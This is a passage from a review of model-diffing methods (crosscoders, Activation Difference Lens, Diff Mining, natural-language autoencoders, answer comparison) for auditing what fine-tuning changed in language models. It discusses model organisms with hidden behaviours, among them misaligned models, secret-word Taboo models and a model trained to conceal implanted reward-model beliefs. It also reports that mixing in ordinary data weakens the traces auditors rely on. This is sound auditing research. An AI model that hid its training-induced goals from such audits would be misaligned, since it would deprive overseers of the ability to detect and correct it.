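Both models refuse requests on such subjects in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms, but the DFC may also have split concepts the models share into pairs of features. The researchers found no such counterparts for the political features, with no CCP alignment feature among those reserved for Llama and no American exceptionalism feature among those reserved for Qwen.

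They also tested whether features were exclusive to one model without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map, with a constant offset, between the two models' activations and used it to translate a feature's decoder vector from one model to the other. They then steered each model with its version of the vector and had Claude rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature whose effect doesn't carry over scores 5. Features that the DFC reserved for one model scored 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive features, and all the main political, identity and copyright features scored 5.

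A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama feature for floating islands scored 5 because Llama began to describe island resorts, while Qwen repeated "the user is the user". Qwen probably does have some representation of islands. A random sample of features with the top score included hiking trails and winter weather for Llama, and leap years and Linux installation for Qwen. The score therefore can't establish that the other model lacks a concept. The researchers claim only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart, and they recommend the DFC for finding candidates for further tests.

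### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

Two models can also differ in how they use their parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, March 2026) trained one small model of each kind on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. Both models had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token.

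The researchers then trained crosscoders on the output of the third layer. An ordinary crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that this method overestimates how much the models have in common. They switched to a BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared features, which must have the same decoder vector in both models. This version explained about 87 per cent of the variance.

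| Relative decoder norm | Class | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Mixture-of-experts only | 910 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Shared | 18,940 |
| 0.7 to 1 | Dense only | 3,226 |

The mixture model thus had far fewer exclusive features, but the cut-offs are loose. At a relative decoder norm of 0.7, a "dense-only" feature's decoder vector is still 60 per cent as long in the mixture model as in the dense model. The paper also doesn't mention rescaling the activations, so larger activations in the dense model could account for some of the imbalance.

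Designated shared features are also a problem because nothing makes separately trained models use the same direction for the same concept. Suppose a concept points along (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other. An ordinary crosscoder feature can reconstruct both exactly, using decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of zero. A designated shared feature has to write the same vector to both models, and the best choice is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves half the squared length unexplained. Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a feature isn't shared. But some of the shared features had almost exactly opposite directions, which unrelated coordinates alone wouldn't normally produce.

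This may also be why Chaudhari and colleagues had to give designated shared features about 70 per cent of the ordinary penalty. When they tried the 10 to 20 per cent that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had used for fine-tuned models, the reconstructions were poor.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture model develops more specialised representations. Yet a specialised feature would normally be active less often, and the mixture model's exclusive features were active more often than shared ones. Only the dense model's exclusive features were active less often. The researchers hadn't read the passages that activate the features, and they compared only one pair of models. Two dense models with different random starting values might differ just as much, so comparing them would help separate the effect of the architecture from chance.

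### Checkpoints from one training run

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Checkpoints from the same run have the same tokeniser, width and number of layers, so none of the alignment problems arise. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses crosscoders to study when a model acquires the features it needs for grammar. It uses four checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion parameters.

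| Model | Training tokens at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The researchers chose the checkpoints where the model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement or its middle-layer activations changed most, plus the final checkpoint. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, at the first checkpoint to more than 90 per cent at the third. They then trained L1 crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints.

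A decoder norm shows how strongly a feature is present at a checkpoint but not whether the model uses it for the task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's effect on the choice between a correct and an incorrect verb:

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

effect = m after ablating the feature − m before

After "The octopi", the correct verb is "have" and the wrong one is "has". Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, and ablating a feature changes both to 0.4. Then m rises from −1.1 to 0, so the feature's effect is 1.1. Measuring each feature's effect this way would take too long for thousands of features, so the researchers approximated the effects from gradients.

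The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect, ignoring signs. If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8, its RelIE values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another therefore gets the same value for both.

These are some of the features from Pythia's last three checkpoints.

| What activates the feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
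|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features tended to respond to particular word pieces, and later ones to grammatical classes. Accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, but new features kept becoming important, so a benchmark score can stay level while the model changes how it does the task. OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period.

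Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for each language in BLOOM, a multilingual model. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens and was much higher at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others, and most of the features Hindi shared with them were for punctuation. The researchers describe features for single languages gradually merging into multilingual ones. Their examples only partly fit this description, because a relative-pronoun feature that covered five languages was already as important at 6 billion tokens as it was later.

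RelIE was tested by ablating the ten most important features for each task one at a time and measuring the actual effects. In one Pythia comparison, RelIE had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the measured ratio of effects at two checkpoints, compared with 0.32 for relative decoder norm. RelIE usually did better, although decoder norm did slightly better in a few OLMo comparisons. This shows that the gradient estimate is accurate for the strongest features, but a feature with no effect at an early checkpoint may still have been present in the model then.

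If complete shrinkage has erased the feature's decoder vector at a checkpoint, ablating the feature there also changes nothing, so RelIE would date the concept too late. Latent scaling could detect such cases. The crosscoder was also least accurate at the final checkpoint, where replacing Pythia's activations with the reconstruction raised cross-entropy by 0.54, compared with 0.03 at 1 billion tokens. The researchers attribute this gap to the early model's predictions, which were already so poor that reconstruction errors could make them only slightly worse.

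## Do crosscoders beat simpler ways of finding what fine-tuning changed?

Training a crosscoder usually takes 100 million tokens or more, and researchers then have to work out what its features mean. A simpler method might reveal the same changes with less work. To compare methods, researchers mostly use model organisms, because they know what the fine-tuning was for and can check whether a method reveals it.

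### Scoring a method by what an investigator learns

A typical test has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a model towards a known goal, such as making it believe false facts about baking.
2. Apply the diffing method to the models from before and after fine-tuning.
3. Give the output to an investigator who doesn't know the goal, usually a language-model agent.
4. Have a grader who knows the goal score the investigator's description of it.

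The agent can usually question both models as well, so researchers also test an agent that can only chat with them. The difference between the two agents' scores measures what the method adds.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent various tools for investigating 56 models with hidden behaviours. Some tools produced good evidence but didn't make the agent more successful, because it seldom used them, couldn't separate the evidence from noise or drew the wrong conclusion. None of the tools compared two models, so the benchmark doesn't rank diffing methods, but it does show how much a chat-only baseline can be improved. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0 per cent when a second language model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue. SAEs did little to raise the success rate.

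These tests also depend on how closely the model organisms resemble the models developers release. Developers fine-tune a chat model on many kinds of examples, while a typical organism is trained on data about one thing. Such narrow training may make the changes unusually easy to find.

### Averaging the difference between two models

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found such a mark using their Activation Difference Lens (ADL), a method that doesn't train a dictionary.

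1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
3. Turn each average into a list of tokens. The logit lens treats the vector as the model's final activation and lists the tokens it makes most likely. Patchscope inserts the vector into a short prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and records which token the model predicts.
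4. Add a multiple of each average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests. Use the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent.

Averaging removes whatever varies from text to text. Suppose the differences on three texts are (0.5, 0.9), (0.5, −0.7) and (0.5, −0.2). Their average is (0.5, 0), the part that fine-tuning added to all three.

The researchers tested ADL on 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Six others played Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The last showed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

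For the cat-loving model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee". Across the organisms, 20 to 80 per cent of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training.

They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, and higher scores required specific details.

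| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agents did well on the Taboo models, whose replies openly mention the game. On the other models, ten times as many prompts didn't make up for not having the ADL results. AuditBench tested different models, but it suggests that a chat agent with better tools might have narrowed the gap.

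### Why narrow organisms are easy to read

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by adding the same cake-related vector to its activations on every text. To test this, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models' activations, using the original model's values. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models they tried, but improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them.

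Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that produces a chat model, left little or no readable trace. The agent identified the narrow goal about as well when some organisms were compared with the raw base model instead of the chat model, even though the difference then included all the chat training too. ADL's high scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a normal new release.

One remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding just 4,000 weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 no agent averaged above grade 2. One of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, so part of the drop may come from weaker learning rather than better concealment.

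Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They trained 61 small organisms, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tested the organisms partly with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Logit-lens results, however, tended to show weaker traces in the mixed models. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than they first seem to, but mixing doesn't reliably make an organism hard to interpret.

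Other choices had a larger effect. When Szablewski and colleagues trained a new model on an existing organism's answers, the oracle identified the quirk 16.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 41.1 per cent for the directly trained organisms. Quirks built into the model's original preference training, instead of added afterwards, were also usually among the hardest to find. A method's score depends heavily on how the organism was built, even when the behaviour and its strength are the same. Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main results because SAEs gave little valid signal.

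### A crosscoder that looks for differences

The changes in narrowly fine-tuned model organisms are easy to find with ADL but hard to find with an ordinary crosscoder. ADL subtracts what the models share, while a crosscoder has to reconstruct it. Only a limited number of crosscoder features can be active at once, and shared features take up most of that limit, leaving little room for small, rare changes.

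Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder to change this balance. They reserve a fifth of the dictionary for features that the models share, and give these features their own, larger allowance of active places. Shared features then can't crowd out the rest. They also add a loss that depends on the difference between the models:

extra loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (D_tuned − D_base) z_Δ‖²

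Here z_Δ holds the activations of the features outside the shared part. A feature that writes the same vector to both models contributes nothing to the predicted difference, so only features whose two decoder vectors differ can lower this loss. If a crosscoder fails to reconstruct a change of length 0.4, the ordinary loss and the extra loss each rise by 0.16. If the extra loss had a weight of 10, missing the change would raise the total loss by eleven times as much as it would with the ordinary loss alone. Unlike an SAE trained only on differences, the Delta-Crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations, so a researcher can check whether a feature was already present before fine-tuning.

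The extra loss helps only on text where the models differ. An auditor may not know which text that is, so Kassem and colleagues used the models to generate it. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text. If the fine-tuned model suggests risky investments in its answers, the training text contains examples of that behaviour. The 200,000 answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

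They tested the method on ten organisms of the same four types used to test ADL. For each organism, they took the three features outside the shared part whose relative decoder norms most favoured the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering and the top activating passages connected a feature to the known goal.

| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
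| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 |

The third row gives a range because the paper lists five organisms in one place and counts four in another. The lead is large enough that this hardly matters. A bigger concern is that the researchers knew each goal when they judged whether a feature matched it. They also included the fine-tuning data in the training text where they had it, although they report that leaving it out didn't change the results much.

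Some of the features affected behavior rather than just identifying a topic. In the misaligned models, one feature controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Adding the first to the original model's activations made that model give misaligned answers too, so its later layers could already respond to that feature's direction. In a model trained on false baking facts, one feature made the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Steering never made the Taboo model say its secret word, "gold", but the word appeared in the passages that most strongly activated one feature.

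A method designed to find differences between models might report some that don't exist. To test for this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative decoder norms outside the shared part were between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature stood out. This test is easy to pass because the difference between identical models is zero on every token. Comparing two models that had received slightly different harmless training would be a harder test.

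### Does it match the simpler method?

Kassem and colleagues conclude that the Delta-Crosscoder matches ADL. They gave a GPT-5.2 grader each feature's top five passages and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the goal. The two methods scored similarly on misaligned models and false facts, and both got perfect scores on Taboo. ADL did better on the cat-loving model.

This comparison is only weak evidence. The researchers used the best published scores for ADL instead of running it again, and those scores came from a different grader and an agent that could question the models. This favours ADL. On the other hand, the top passages could include text from the fine-tuning data, which ADL never uses. It is unclear whether these advantages cancel out.

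### Differences in next-token scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, skip the activations altogether and compare the two models' logits, or next-token scores.

1. Run both models on about 1,000 ordinary texts and compare their logits at the first 30 positions.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and give the investigator the most frequent ones.

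This can reveal changes that would almost never show up in a conversation. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" in an unrelated sentence from one in a billion to one in ten million. The model still won't say "cake", but the word's logit has risen by about 4.6, which may be enough to put it on the list. ADL's steering needs a stronger signal because it has to change the text without making it incoherent.

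Kocher and colleagues used the same agent and grading rubric as Minder, Slocum and colleagues, and varied the proportion of ordinary text in the fine-tuning data. Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better agent scores at every proportion, including those where ADL had mostly failed.

They also tried Diff Mining on a model with 52 implanted beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One belief was that recipes should include chocolate even when it doesn't fit. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. In earlier auditing exercises, some human teams had failed to find the hidden goal after tens of hours. The Diff Mining list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. Running the method on Spanish text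 produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

A matching token such as "chocolate" is a clue, but an auditor couldn't infer from it alone that the model adds chocolate to unsuitable recipes. Some matches could also be accidental, since a list with words such as "math" and "Tech" would probably overlap with some of 52 varied beliefs by chance. An auditor would have to test each suspicion by questioning the model.

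A single list also mixes the effects of unrelated changes. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues used nonnegative matrix factorisation on the logit differences to group tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words and another contained mostly code-related words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

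### Describing a difference in words

A list of tokens reveals little about how a model behaves, so other researchers have tried to get full descriptions. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first writes a description of an activation vector, and the second reconstructs the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the vector.

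NLAs are trained on single activations, and this training doesn't guarantee that they can describe the difference between two. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first checked this with thousands of word analogies. For example, they subtracted the activations for "man" from those for "king", added those for "woman", and used the NLA to describe the result. At the most informative position, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the word that completes the analogy, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

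They then applied NLAs to Taboo models with 20 different secret words, built from each of four original models. The descriptions named the secret word for most of them. The strongest signals came from template tokens and the system prompt, before the user's request begins. The difference there is the same for every request, so an auditor doesn't need to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Some successes were false, because the NLAs often produced "book" and "song" whatever the secret word was. Further training on differences raised the share of descriptions that named the right word from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, on organisms left out of that training. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

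Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used the pipeline of Minder, Slocum and colleagues to run four methods on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the average grade over five runs. Only the chat-only agent could send prompts to the models, up to five.

| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
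| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods that use activations did better than chat. Their ranking is less certain because it is based on three organisms and differs between them. The NLA's descriptions usually began with a remark about genre, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only briefly. The agent mistook the repeated remarks about genre for the main finding. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same problem when agents couldn't separate evidence from noise.

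Activation oracles may have more room to improve. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle did better when given activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, with the largest improvement on diffing tasks. NLAs can be used on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, but the one for Qwen2.5-7B failed on a version trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code.

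### Comparing only the answers

The simplest approach is to ask two models the same questions and have a third model describe how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected pairs of answers to 1,000 real user requests. A language model listed the differences within each pair, a clustering program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis about the two models.

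They compared this with a method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The method runs both sets of answers through a separate "reader" model and uses an SAE on that model to find features that activate more often on one set. These features describe the text of the answers, not the activations of the models being compared, so the experiment doesn't test crosscoders.

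A judge checked the hypotheses on 500 new requests. Both methods predicted about equally well which model would show a behaviour, but the method that used only a language model produced more general descriptions. When Google changed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to use more tables, this method's hypothesis was that the new version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method's hypothesis was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens.

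Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although it did so in only 3.4 per cent of cases. Only the plain language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither method found the hidden behaviour of a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. That assumption hardly affected the answers to these requests, and Kempf and colleagues point out that comparing answers can't reveal a difference that the answers don't contain. Access to the activations might have helped, but they didn't test this.

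### Which comparisons are fair?

Few of these experiments put a crosscoder and a simpler method through the same test.

| Comparison | Same models and measure? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADL and chat-only agents | Yes, on 33 organisms | ADL ahead |
| Diff Mining and ADL | Yes, with several data mixtures | Diff Mining ahead |
| ADL, activation oracle, NLA and chat | Yes, on three organisms from one model | ADL ahead on average |
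| Answers compared with and without an SAE | Yes, on three pairs of models | About level |
| Delta-Crosscoder and other crosscoders | Yes, but the researchers judged success themselves | Delta-Crosscoder ahead |
| Delta-Crosscoder and ADL | No, different graders and inputs | Roughly level |

There is no good evidence that crosscoders beat simpler methods at naming the goal of narrow fine-tuning. The best crosscoder result is a rough tie with ADL, and Diff Mining beat ADL in a fairer test. We don't know whether Diff Mining beats the Delta-Crosscoder, because nobody has run both on the same model organisms with the same agent.

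The simpler methods also take less compute. With the settings above, ADL averages differences at 50,000 token positions and Diff Mining compares logits at 30,000, while the Delta-Crosscoder trains on 200 million tokens. Kassem and colleagues point out that the Delta-Crosscoder's features need no agent to interpret them, which saves some work later. Diff Mining needs each model's full list of next-token scores but not its activations. Comparing answers needs only ordinary access to the models, so an outside auditor can do it.

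The case for crosscoders is stronger when a researcher wants to know how a behaviour works. ADL computes one average vector at each position, so if fine-tuning made two changes, the vector mixes them. The Delta-Crosscoder found separate features for harmful answers and refusals, and the researchers could steer with each. They couldn't intervene on a list of tokens or a summary of answers. Tracing the computation behind crosscoder features still requires other tools, such as transcoder adapters.

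Crosscoders may also be more useful for broad fine-tuning with many unrelated changes. ADL found almost nothing when it compared base models with chat models, whereas BatchTopK crosscoders found separate, readable features for false statements by the user, missing information and several kinds of refusal. These results come from different studies, and researchers didn't know everything that chat training had changed, so they couldn't count what the crosscoders missed. Diff Mining can separate at least two topics and found clues to many of the 52 beliefs implanted in one model, but no one has published a crosscoder's score on that model.

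Crosscoders also work on models with different tokenisers and widths, where ADL can't subtract the activations and Diff Mining can't directly subtract the scores. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* recommends them as a first step for finding "unknown unknowns", followed by other tests. For a model and its fine-tuned version, it makes more sense to start with Diff Mining and a comparison of the two models' answers, then train a crosscoder if these leave something unexplained.

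The 52-belief model would be a good test of that advice because, unlike most model organisms, it has many separate changes, and researchers know what they are. They could give the same agent either a Delta-Crosscoder's features or a Diff Mining list, and count how many beliefs it states correctly in each case.
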